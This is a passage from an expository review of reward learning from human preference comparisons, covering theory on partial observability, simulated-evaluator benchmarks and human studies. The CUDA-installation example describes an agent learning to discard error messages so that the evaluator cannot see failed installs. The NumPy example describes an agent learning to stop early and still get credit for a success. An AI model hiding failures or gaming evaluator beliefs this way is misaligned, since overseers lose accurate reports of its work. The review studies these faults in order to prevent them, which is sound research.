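If evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, they could work out the policy's average return without observing anything, and there would be no gap between J_obs and J. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

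### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator may value a trajectory too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories that a policy π produces. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overrate it more (higher Ē⁺) and it looks better to them (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if evaluators underrate it less (lower Ē⁻) but it does worse on the real goal (lower J). Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

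Overjustification is the less obvious fault, since informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an advisor. This gives the advisor a fuller picture than a 15-minute explanation would, but leaves no time to plan what to do next.

The main theorem concerns deterministic observations. Let π\* be a policy that is best under the intended reward but not under the learned one, and let π_obs be best under the learned reward but not under the intended one. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π\*.

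The theorem follows from the definitions in a few lines. For any trajectory, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Because π_obs has a higher J_obs than π\* and a lower J, the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, so Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

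The theorem classifies what can go wrong but doesn't limit how bad it gets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as an inequality that connects the two. If J_obs − J is the evaluation error of a policy, then

evaluation error of π_obs − evaluation error of π\* ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_obs)

The right side is the policy loss. Evaluators who overrate every policy by the same amount therefore cause no loss, and the loss can be large only if they misjudge some policies much more than others.

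### When hiding an error becomes the best policy

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In the first example, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can run this installation normally, or add an instruction that discards error messages. The log of a normal run shows either result, but with the added instruction it shows only a success. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

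A log that mentions only the drivers has two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden this, for a return of −4 − r. If h is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, the log looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A log with a visible failure is worth −4. Discarding errors therefore looks better than normal logging whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means

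h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honesty earns more reward. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The table applies the paper's formulas with r = 1 to a CUDA installation that succeeds half the time and to one that succeeds one time in ten.

| Policy after installing the drivers | Intended return, 50% success | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Intended return, 10% success | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
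|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the best policy is to install CUDA with a normal log, but the standard algorithm learns a policy that discards errors. This is deceptive inflation, because evaluators overrate the learned policy by 1.5 on average.

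A suspicious evaluator can also cause a policy loss, as in the second setting. CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop, but the evaluator mistakes the short log for a cover-up and underrates stopping by 5.4. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the log shows it hid nothing. This overjustification results in a policy loss of 3.5.

Stopping is the best policy whenever the chance of success is below one third. But if success is possible at all, the standard algorithm never learns to stop, whatever the evaluator believes, so making the evaluator more or less suspicious wouldn't help. Discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a log with a success.

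### When needless logging becomes the best policy

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. Compared with stopping after Python, such a success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. A "verbose" option adds a long report that the evaluator would rather not read, so a success with this option is worth r less.

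When the log shows only Python, now either the agent stopped or NumPy installed quietly. Let d be the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet installation, and suppose again that half of all attempts succeed and r = 1. The returns below exclude the reward for Python.

| Policy after installing Python | Intended return | Apparent return, d = 0.1 | Apparent return, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
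| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Default logging is best, but the standard algorithm doesn't learn it from either evaluator. One who doubts that NumPy is there (d = 0.1) trains the agent to produce unwanted reports, while a trusting one (d = 0.9) trains it to do nothing and get credit for success. The learned behavior switches at d = [p(6 − r) − 1]/5, where p is the chance of success. In this example, the switch is at d = 0.3. No value of d makes default logging look best, because stopping always leaves a clean log, while default logging leaves one only when it succeeds.

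By the definitions, the lazy agent shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It shows overjustification because evaluators never underrate an agent that stops, but they underrate default logging by 0.25 on average, since they aren't quite certain that a quiet success happened. Overjustification as defined therefore covers more than excessive explanation.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by training agents on answers from simulated evaluators, over a range of beliefs and penalties. In the CUDA example, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, they did so in all but four combinations, where the agent used the verbose option although the theory predicted that it would stop. The environments were tiny, and the simulated evaluators followed the model by construction, so the tests confirm the derivation but don't show how often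 trained systems behave this way.

### What a learner gains by knowing the belief

Part of the error comes from training the learner as if evaluators saw everything. If the learner has a model of what evaluators believe happened, it can compute V(o) with a candidate reward, use it to predict each answer, and adjust the reward until the predictions match. In the NumPy example, the learner would no longer assign a lazy agent the full value that the evaluator inferred from the clean log.

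Even unlimited answers may then leave several rewards in the running. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits all the answers exactly when it equals

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every possible observation, so it changes no answer, and it must come from some reward function on states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. Unlike differences in how rewards divide the same return among the steps, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

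In the CUDA example, an evaluator who sees a success in the log can't tell whether the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, their answers determine only the average value of a success, which is 10. A reward of 10 for each kind of success fits these answers perfectly, but so does a reward of 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for one with error messages switched off. An agent trained on the second reward will switch off error messages, even though the learner had an exactly correct model of the evaluator.

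In the NumPy example, other trajectories resolve the ambiguity. The agent can also try to install NumPy before Python, which always fails and leaves an error in the log. Comparing this failure with an empty log shows that a failure lowers the return by 1. Python followed by a visible NumPy failure is also unambiguous, so adding 1 to its return gives the return of Python alone. The clean log could mean either Python alone or Python plus a quiet NumPy success, and the learner can now solve for the value of the quiet success. With d = 0.1, the return of the clean log appears to be 0.5 higher than that of Python alone, so a quiet success must add 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is correct.

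The evaluator's belief alone cannot determine the returns when observations are deterministic and some trajectories look alike, because there are fewer distinct observations than trajectories and so fewer equations than unknown returns. In the CUDA example, eight trajectories produce only five different logs. Determining the returns then also requires the assumption that each return is the sum of the rewards for the states in the trajectory. Adding this assumption is enough in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example.

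In a small test, Lang and colleagues gave both kinds of learner the exact choice probabilities of simulated evaluators in the four settings discussed above, all with r = 1.

| Setting | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, h = 0.5 | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal log |
| CUDA, 10% success, h = 0.9 | Normal log | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, d = 0.9 | Stops | Default log | Default log |
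| NumPy, 50% success, d = 0.1 | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the standard learner found it in none. The theory guaranteed only the two NumPy results, since the ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck. They also construct a case in which some rewards that fit the evaluator's answers lead to worse policies than the standard algorithm does, so modeling the evaluator correctly doesn't always improve the policy.

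### If the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Nobody will know an evaluator's belief exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the belief causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. Treat the beliefs as a matrix with a row for each set of observations and a column for each trajectory. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

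size of the error in G ≤ ρ × size of G × Q

Q depends only on the true belief matrix and the structure of the task. It is large when the beliefs barely distinguish between some return functions. The same theorem also bounds the policy loss.

The NumPy example shows why Q matters. Suppose the evaluator's true d is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.6. The clean log looks worth 2.5, so the learner values a quiet success at 2.5/0.6 = 4.2 instead of the correct 5, and default logging still scores highest. If the true d is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, the learner values a quiet success at only 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the agent goes back to verbose logging. The learner was off by 0.1 both times, but the error mattered more in the second case because an evaluator who rarely credits the agent with a quiet success reveals little about what one is worth.

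### Can anyone know what evaluators believe?

Belief-aware learning requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but these differ from person to person, and even a rational evaluator's beliefs depend on what kind of agent they expect to be judging. The evaluator's answers alone can't separate beliefs from values, because different combinations of the two can produce the same answers, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued for values and biases. For example, an evaluator who scores a clean log highly may trust the agent or may simply like short logs.

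The model also keeps the evaluators' belief fixed throughout training, but real evaluators might learn. If they found out that the agent always discards errors, they would read every log without a CUDA message as a hidden failure, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. The model's return depends only on what happened during the trajectory; *RLHS* (2025) treats people's mispredictions of an interaction's later consequences as a separate problem.

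Lang and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment. Someone reading a log doesn't assign probabilities to every possible arrangement of files on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest that people form expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether the program works.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, rebuilt the theory on this idea. Each trajectory has features of different strengths, and each feature has a value to the evaluator:

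return = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (value of the feature)

feedback = Σ (strength the evaluator believes in) × (value of the feature)

The learner knows both kinds of strength, solves the second equation for the values, and puts them into the first. For simplicity, the main part of the paper assumes that evaluators state scores directly, and an appendix deals with choices. In one example, a child scores four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. If the learner knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction the child perceives in each story, these scores determine the value the child places on each feature. The child likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

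This version also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it, such as a reader who can't tell whether a proof is correct. In another of the paper's examples, an evaluator scores pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Suppose working code is worth 4 and a flaw −10. The evaluator gives the flawed code a 4. If the evaluator notices no flaw in any other piece, the scores contain no information about the value of flaws, and a reward that favours flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them. Adding one piece of working code whose flaw the evaluator does notice solves the problem. That piece scores −6, so the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the first piece's score from 4 to −6.

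In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believe they see in the examples. The evaluators may be wrong about many of those examples, as long as the learner models their errors correctly. This is a demanding condition. In the code example, the learner's model must include both the flaw and the evaluator's failure to notice it, and a designer who knew enough to build that model could tell the evaluator about the flaw.

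Lang and Forré therefore looked for a weaker requirement. They say that one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's true one and leaves no ambiguity, any reward that fits the feedback under it gives the correct returns, so the learner doesn't need to know the true model. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity.

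In the paper's example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand or the button is. If the learner allows any reward for pressing, it can't rule out a reward function that gives 1 for a press in a certain wrong position and −1 for its upside-down mirror image, because the two presses look the same from below. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that turning or mirroring the scene doesn't change its value. This assumption is much easier to justify than a detailed account of what the evaluator believes.

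Open-ended tasks lack such symmetries. Li and colleagues object that the 2024 approach requires someone to specify belief states by hand, which is impractical when an agent works in free-form language. They instead train a second model to look for deception in the full trajectory, and penalise the agent when a separate check supports that model's finding. Lang and Forré propose to keep modelling beliefs, but to use features from large pretrained models to represent both what happened and what an evaluator would think had happened. For this to work, the concepts people use must be weighted sums of the model's features, and the same weights must also translate the model's representation of the evaluator's beliefs into those concepts. Research on sparse autoencoders, which extract human-readable concepts from language models in a similar linear way, makes the first condition plausible. Lang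 and Forré leave empirical tests of the proposal to future work.

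## Experiments with simulated evaluators: how much damage each error does

The mathematics shows which errors remain even with unlimited data, but not how much damage an error does to a system that learns from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. Researchers measure that damage with simulated evaluators. They choose a task with a known reward function, such as making a simulated robot walk, and use that reward to represent what people want. A program compares segments by this reward, with an error that the researchers have built in. The learner gets only the program's answers, fits a reward to them and trains a policy. The researchers then score the policy on the known reward, which they could not do with real people.

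### The B-Pref evaluators

The standard set of defects comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose evaluators later studies still copy. Their program receives two segments, A and B, of H steps each, and answers as follows:

1. If both partial returns are below a threshold δ_skip, it declines to compare.
2. If the partial returns differ by less than δ_equal, it calls the segments equal.
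3. Otherwise it picks A with probability σ( β [ Σ γ^(H−t) r(A, t) − Σ γ^(H−t) r(B, t) ] ), where r(A, t) is the known reward at step t of A.
4. It reverses this choice with probability ε.

The constant β sets how closely the choice follows the reward. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and in the limit of infinite β the program always picks the better segment. Each simulated evaluator differs from the oracle, a perfect evaluator, in one setting.

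| Evaluator | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0) | Always picks the higher partial return |
| Stoc (noisy) | β = 1 | Errs mostly when the segments are close |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Declines if both segments are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Calls close segments equal |

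Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a segment, so they rise as the policy improves. If that average is 25 for a 50-step segment, both thresholds are 2.5.

The noisy evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it picks a segment that is better by 5 about 99% of the time. Its error rate depends on the units of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten makes it far more accurate. The mistaken evaluator is wrong one time in ten however wide the gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that it therefore gives some answers that no reward function can explain.

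Of the five defective evaluators, only Myopic consistently prefers a feature of the trajectory, namely a good ending. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip 65% of the weight. If the feeding robot spills food 40 steps before the end, a penalty of 10 counts as only 0.15.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two tasks for a robot arm (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). One algorithm was an updated version of the 2017 method. The other, PEBBLE, first lets the robot explore without any reward, so that the evaluator has more varied behaviour to compare. They scored each walking policy by dividing its return by that of a policy trained on the known reward, and each arm policy by its success rate. They published the scores for each task as charts, without exact figures. Both algorithms did fairly well with the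 oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly with Stoc and Mistake, which give wrong answers. In their summary of the results, Lee and colleagues don't place Myopic in either group.

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got better policies with Skip and Equal than with the oracle. A likely reason is that the oracle picks a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, and the fitting procedure then treats a trivial difference as a clear preference.

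They also tried the 2017 method's allowance for careless answers, which replaces each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. On Walker with the Mistake evaluator, this helped marginally.

### More wrong answers, and methods that resist them

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter for wrong answers to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that is very improbable under the current reward is suspect. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ. The reward then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for its reverse. The loss on a flipped answer is therefore at least

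−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If correct answers have a loss of at most 0.1, flipped ones have a loss of at least 2.35. RIME discards answers whose loss exceeds a threshold near this lower bound, and reverses those above a second, higher threshold. Unfamiliar behaviour can also raise the loss on correct answers, so the first threshold includes an allowance that shrinks during training. An untrained reward would make the filter's early decisions arbitrary, so Cheng and colleagues first train the reward to reproduce PEBBLE's exploration bonus. RIME outperformed earlier methods on six robot tasks with Mistake evaluators.

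*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, which puts all the segments that won a comparison in one group and all the losers in another, instead of learning from each pair. It trains a network to represent each group as a whole, then rewards behaviour for resembling the winners. A bad segment that won through a wrong answer has little effect, because it doesn't look like the rest of its group. SARA does not build on RIME, which Rajaram and colleagues consider hard to adapt to a fixed set of comparisons because it collects new ones throughout training.

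Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with three other methods. Preference Transformer fits a Bradley-Terry reward. A second version drops up to 30% of the comparisons, choosing those with the largest loss. DPPO trains a policy directly, without a reward. All four methods learned from 100 to 500 comparisons per task, some of them made by people. The researchers added random flips to these comparisons. The 0% row therefore has no added errors, but some of its answers may still be wrong. The figures are averages calculated from the normalised returns for the six tasks in their main results.

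| Added flips | Preference Transformer | Same, dropping high losses | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA lost almost nothing at flip rates up to 20% and about 7 points at 40%. When Rajaram and colleagues removed the grouping and had the network compare individual segments, the return on one task with 20% flips fell from 83 to 64. A statistical test favoured SARA over each rival (p < 0.01), but it treated each task's results at the four flip rates as independent. Scores on single tasks were erratic. On one task, DPPO dropped from 108 to 29 with 20% flips, then reached 55 with 40%.

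The small effect of 10% flips is surprising, since Cheng and colleagues cite B-Pref as evidence that this rate can dramatically reduce performance. The difference may arise because Rajaram and colleagues trained their policies on fixed recordings, so a policy could not try new behaviour that a faulty reward overrates. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 76.2 in this setting, about the same as those trained on rewards learned without added flips. On one walking task with 40% flips, the Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, yet the policy still scored 94, compared with 108 for a policy trained on the true reward. Tests on recordings therefore probably understate how much wrong answers would reduce the performance of a robot that continues to explore.

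Another approach relies less on the comparisons. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first learn from recordings how an environment behaves, then use comparisons only to specify the task and fine-tune what they have learned. They report that their method is robust to noisy answers.

### Errors that depend on what the evaluator sees

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the flip rate depend on the pair and compared the results with those of uniform flips at the same overall rates, from 10 to 40%. In one version, evaluators err more on similar trajectories, for example with a flip rate of 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the two trajectories. In others, they err on pairs whose joint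 torques differ greatly, or on pairs whose values under the current reward are closest.

On Walker, RIME performed better with torque-related label flips than with uniform ones, and the difference grew at higher error rates. In some other settings, errors that depended on the pair of trajectories being compared significantly worsened its performance. Methods with no filter outperformed RIME in most settings. Li, Kethireddy and Das attribute RIME's difficulty to its assumption that errors have no pattern.

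This is the closest these experiments come to comparing random and systematic errors at equal rates, but it does not make that comparison. The flip rate depends on which two trajectories the evaluator compares, and the model assumes that it stays the same when they swap places. Torque-related flips therefore help the high-torque trajectory when it should lose and harm it when it should win, whereas an evaluator with a systematic error would favour it in both cases. None of the trajectory experiments in this section compares such a bias with random flips at the same error rate, so they do not show how much worse it is in practice.

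RIME's formula suggests that a strong bias would be worse for RIME. Suppose evaluators overrate finished-looking trajectories so much that 95% of their answers about a large class of pairs are wrong. A reward that fits these answers gives each wrong one a loss of 0.05 and each correct one 3.0. With ρ = 0.1 and no extra allowance, the filter would keep the wrong answers and discard the correct ones. SARA would have a similar problem, because finished-looking segments would dominate the group of winners.

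Two studies of language models address consistent errors directly, although they involve single responses rather than trajectories. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a cheap, biased automatic evaluator. Let a be the weight on correcting towards the human labels, n their number, B the size of the automatic evaluator's bias, and S the random variation that its labels cannot help to remove. With unlimited automatic labels and the best choice of the method's other setting, the squared error of each training update is

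error = (1 − a)² B² + a² S/n

and the best weight is a = B²/(B² + S/n). If S = 1 and n = 100, a small bias of 0.1 gives a weight of one half and an error of 0.005, half of what full correction would leave. A bias of 1 gives a weight of 0.99, so the automatic labels barely help beyond reducing random variation. More of them would not reduce B.

In an accompanying experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained models with many settings, using an automatic evaluator with a bias of either 0 or 0.5. The most accurate models relied almost entirely on the automatic labels when the bias was 0, and on a mixture of labels when it was 0.5. The score measured agreement with preferences rather than the quality of a policy, and the two bias levels were not matched for error rate.

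Graded answers let a reward model correct for one kind of consistent error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit a reward to answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn from the data how large a reward difference each grade requires. If evaluators shift every answer one grade towards the stronger end, the learned boundaries between grades can move to compensate, leaving the reward differences largely unchanged. The boundaries can't correct for random changes of grade in this way, because there is no consistent shift to learn. They are also the same for all pairs, so if evaluators shift their answers only in favour of longer responses, the reward model will still learn to value length.

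### Failures when every answer is correct

The experiments by Tien and colleagues described earlier serve as a control for all of these studies, because the policies failed although every answer was correct. The learner had picked up features that merely accompanied success, such as the speed of the reaching arm's joints, and more correct answers did not reliably help:

| Correct comparisons | Reaching: new pairs ordered correctly | Reaching: success | Feeding: new pairs ordered correctly | Feeding: success |
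|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 89.1% | 6% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 96.0% | 44% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 97.6% | 60% |

With the true reward, the success rates were 83% and 99%. In the reaching task, the average true return was worse with the largest dataset (−42.7) than with the smallest (−13.3).

Changing the reward model's inputs made a large difference. The reaching arm performed drastically better when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles, joint speeds and other inputs that do not affect the true reward. This did not help the feeding robot, whose misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward. For the robot that scratches an itch, the remedy was to add an input that showed directly whether a scratch had succeeded. The reward model had not learned to infer this from the positions and forces, although they contained the necessary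 information.

A bad policy is therefore poor evidence that evaluators made mistakes. In the reaching task, the policy trained on correct comparisons did 73 percentage points worse than the one trained on the true reward. If a study with real evaluators compared its policy only with one trained on the true reward, readers could attribute the whole gap to evaluators' mistakes. The damage from those mistakes is only how much worse the policy does than one trained on correct answers to the same questions.

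Tien and colleagues measured that further loss with simulated evaluators modelled on those of B-Pref. Their noisy evaluator got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong. The reward learned from its comparisons ordered new pairs at least as accurately as one learned from the oracle, but the policy trained with it did far worse. Collecting more comparisons from this evaluator appeared to make the policy even worse, although the error rate stayed about the same.

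Evaluator errors and irrelevant inputs also worsened each other's effects. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues estimated how far training had moved the policy from the behaviour in the comparisons. Noisy answers raised this distance from 7.0 to 8.0 without the irrelevant inputs, and from 4.7 to 13.2 with them. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, however, noise lowered the distance from 7.4 to 6.7. One explanation for the feeding result is that when a correct reward and a spurious one fit the data almost equally well, a few wrong answers are enough to make the spurious one fit better.

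### What simulated evaluators leave out

How much damage an error does depends on the experimental setup. Skip improved on the oracle in B-Pref's Quadruped task but led to much worse policies in the tests by Tien and colleagues, even though it never gives a wrong answer. In B-Pref, the threshold for skipping follows the policy's progress, and new comparisons arrive throughout training. Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons, so skipping pairs of poor trajectories may have removed the examples that show which bad behaviour is worst.

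Simulated confusion can also differ from real confusion. People who can't tell two trajectories apart would presumably guess and be right half the time, since being wrong every time would require knowing the right answer. But the example similarity rule from Li, Kethireddy and Das always gives the wrong answer when the distance is 1 or less, and their rule for close pairs flips every pair below its threshold.

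Most simulated defects are random errors, and experimenters choose their rate rather than measuring it in people. B-Pref introduces its defects one at a time, whereas a real evaluator might be short-sighted, careless and impressed by speed at once. The simulated evaluators also compute their answers from the full known reward, so they never miss a spill because of the camera angle. B-Pref's evaluators judge by partial return, as the standard learner assumes. The learner's preference model is therefore correct by design, apart from the added defect, and these tests cannot show what happens when people judge by segment regret.

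## Studies of people comparing trajectories

Simulated evaluators make the errors their designers choose, so finding out which errors people make requires studying people. Counting those errors requires a correct answer for each comparison, and few tasks that people care about have one. In the grid-world study mentioned earlier, Knox and colleagues got around this by inventing a delivery business and teaching people its prices before asking them to compare trajectories.

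### The delivery task

A yellow van moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, across a map of ten by ten cells. Every reward is an amount of money:

| Event | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Reach the destination, which ends the episode | +50 |
| Hit a sheep, which also ends it | −50 |
| Each move on white road | −1 |
| Each move on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1 |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1 |

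Coins stay in place, so the van can collect the same one repeatedly, but doing so at best cancels the cost of the road. The most profitable plan from every cell is to drive to the destination. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $5. The instructions described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then twice on the real map. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long, by choosing the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers.

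Knox and colleagues also dropped most of the participants. They excluded 58 people who scored below 4.5 on a seven-point test of the rules. They excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. Most pairs therefore received only one or two answers, too few to show how often people disagree about the same clips.

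The second exclusion removed 41% of the people who had passed the test, but occasional slips could explain this. Someone who saw ten pairs that each had a single sheep collision, and slipped on one answer in twenty, would have a 40% chance of being excluded. The remaining answers therefore probably contain fewer careless mistakes than an ordinary workforce's would, and are poor evidence of how often people make them. This may be why, to the researchers' surprise, allowing for a constant share of random answers did not improve any model's predictions in this study. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that one answer in ten is random.

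### What the answers depended on

Knox and colleagues predicted people's answers from the true prices, using partial return in one model and segment regret in the other. They fitted only the scale of the rewards in each model, then tested it on held-out answers. The last column of the table converts the average loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers people chose, e^(−loss).

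| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

These probabilities look low, partly because of ties. The models have no "same" option, so the loss counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The lowest possible loss on a tie is then 0.693, when the model predicts an even split. If one answer in five were a tie with exactly this loss, the loss on the remaining answers would be 0.602 for partial return and 0.543 for regret, or typical probabilities of 55% and 58%. The percentages also don't measure accuracy, since a model that gave the chosen clip a probability of 56% every time would have predicted every choice correctly.

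Compared with guessing, the regret model reduced the loss by 0.120 and the partial return model by 0.073. The difference would probably be smaller on a random sample of clips, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. For example, suppose two vans start in the same cell, from which the best driving earns $30. Van A follows the best route over three cells of brick, which costs $6, and reaches a cell worth $36. Van B drives three cells the wrong way on white road, which costs $3, and ends in a cell worth $27. B has the higher partial return, but A has the lower regret, because A made no mistake and B's mistakes lost $6.

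Knox and colleagues tested whether people considered more than the money earned within a clip by holding the difference in partial return fixed. Whether that difference was −1 or −2, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (rank correlation of about 0.3 or higher, p < 0.0001). Where a clip started and ended therefore influenced their answers independently of partial return.

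The model with three free weights shows how much each part counted. Write V for the most that the van can still earn from a cell. With every difference taken as clip A minus clip B, the fitted model is

log-odds of choosing A = −0.18 × (difference in V at the start) + 0.34 × (difference in partial return) + 0.32 × (difference in V at the end)

In the regret model, the three weights are equal in size and the first is negative. In the partial return model, the first and last weights are zero. People's weights were closer to those of the regret model, but they gave the starting position only about half the weight that model requires. In the brick example, the formula predicts that 87% of people would choose van A.

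Because the start gets a low weight, people can give a van credit for a lucky starting position. Suppose two vans drive perfectly for three moves on white road. One starts five moves from the destination and the other fifteen, so the first is $10 better off at both the start and the end of its clip. Regret predicts an even split because neither van made a mistake. The fitted weights give log-odds of −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4, so 80% would choose the van that started closer.

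The instructions had told the evaluators to care about the van's finances, so picking the van in the better financial position was a sensible way to follow them. It would be a systematic error if the evaluators were supposed to judge the driving. Knox and colleagues believe that training and interface design can influence whether people judge the driving or the finances.

### What each model learned from the answers

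Learning the prices from people's answers is harder than predicting the answers from known prices. To test the harder task, Knox and colleagues fitted a reward to the answers without using the prices, giving it six weights, one for each kind of event. They then computed the best policy under the learned reward and scored it with the true prices, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1. They called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

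With training sets of about 181 comparisons or more, both preference models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18, 36 or 91 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference was statistically significant at 36 and 91 comparisons but not at 18 (p = 0.076).

The success of both models partly reflects how small the problem was. The learner had to find only six numbers, and it already knew which features of the map mattered. Errors in those numbers affect the driving only if they are large enough to change the best route. A neural network that has to discover the relevant features can go wrong in far more ways, as happened in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, where even 52,326 correct comparisons were not enough. The delivery study therefore can't show that the choice of preference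 model stops mattering once there is plenty of data.

Partial return also benefited from a second round of answers, which Knox and colleagues collected solely to improve it. With only the 1,437 answers from the first round, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The two clips in each first-round pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers could not show whether an extra move costs or earns money. This is the constant left undetermined in the mathematical results. The second round added clips that ended at different times, and removing just those clips brought the score back to −12.7. So 181 answers that included pairs with such clips helped partial return more than the 1,437 from the first round.

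The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same prices. The two models did about equally well with the largest training sets, but with about 362 or 91 comparisons, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as the regret model.

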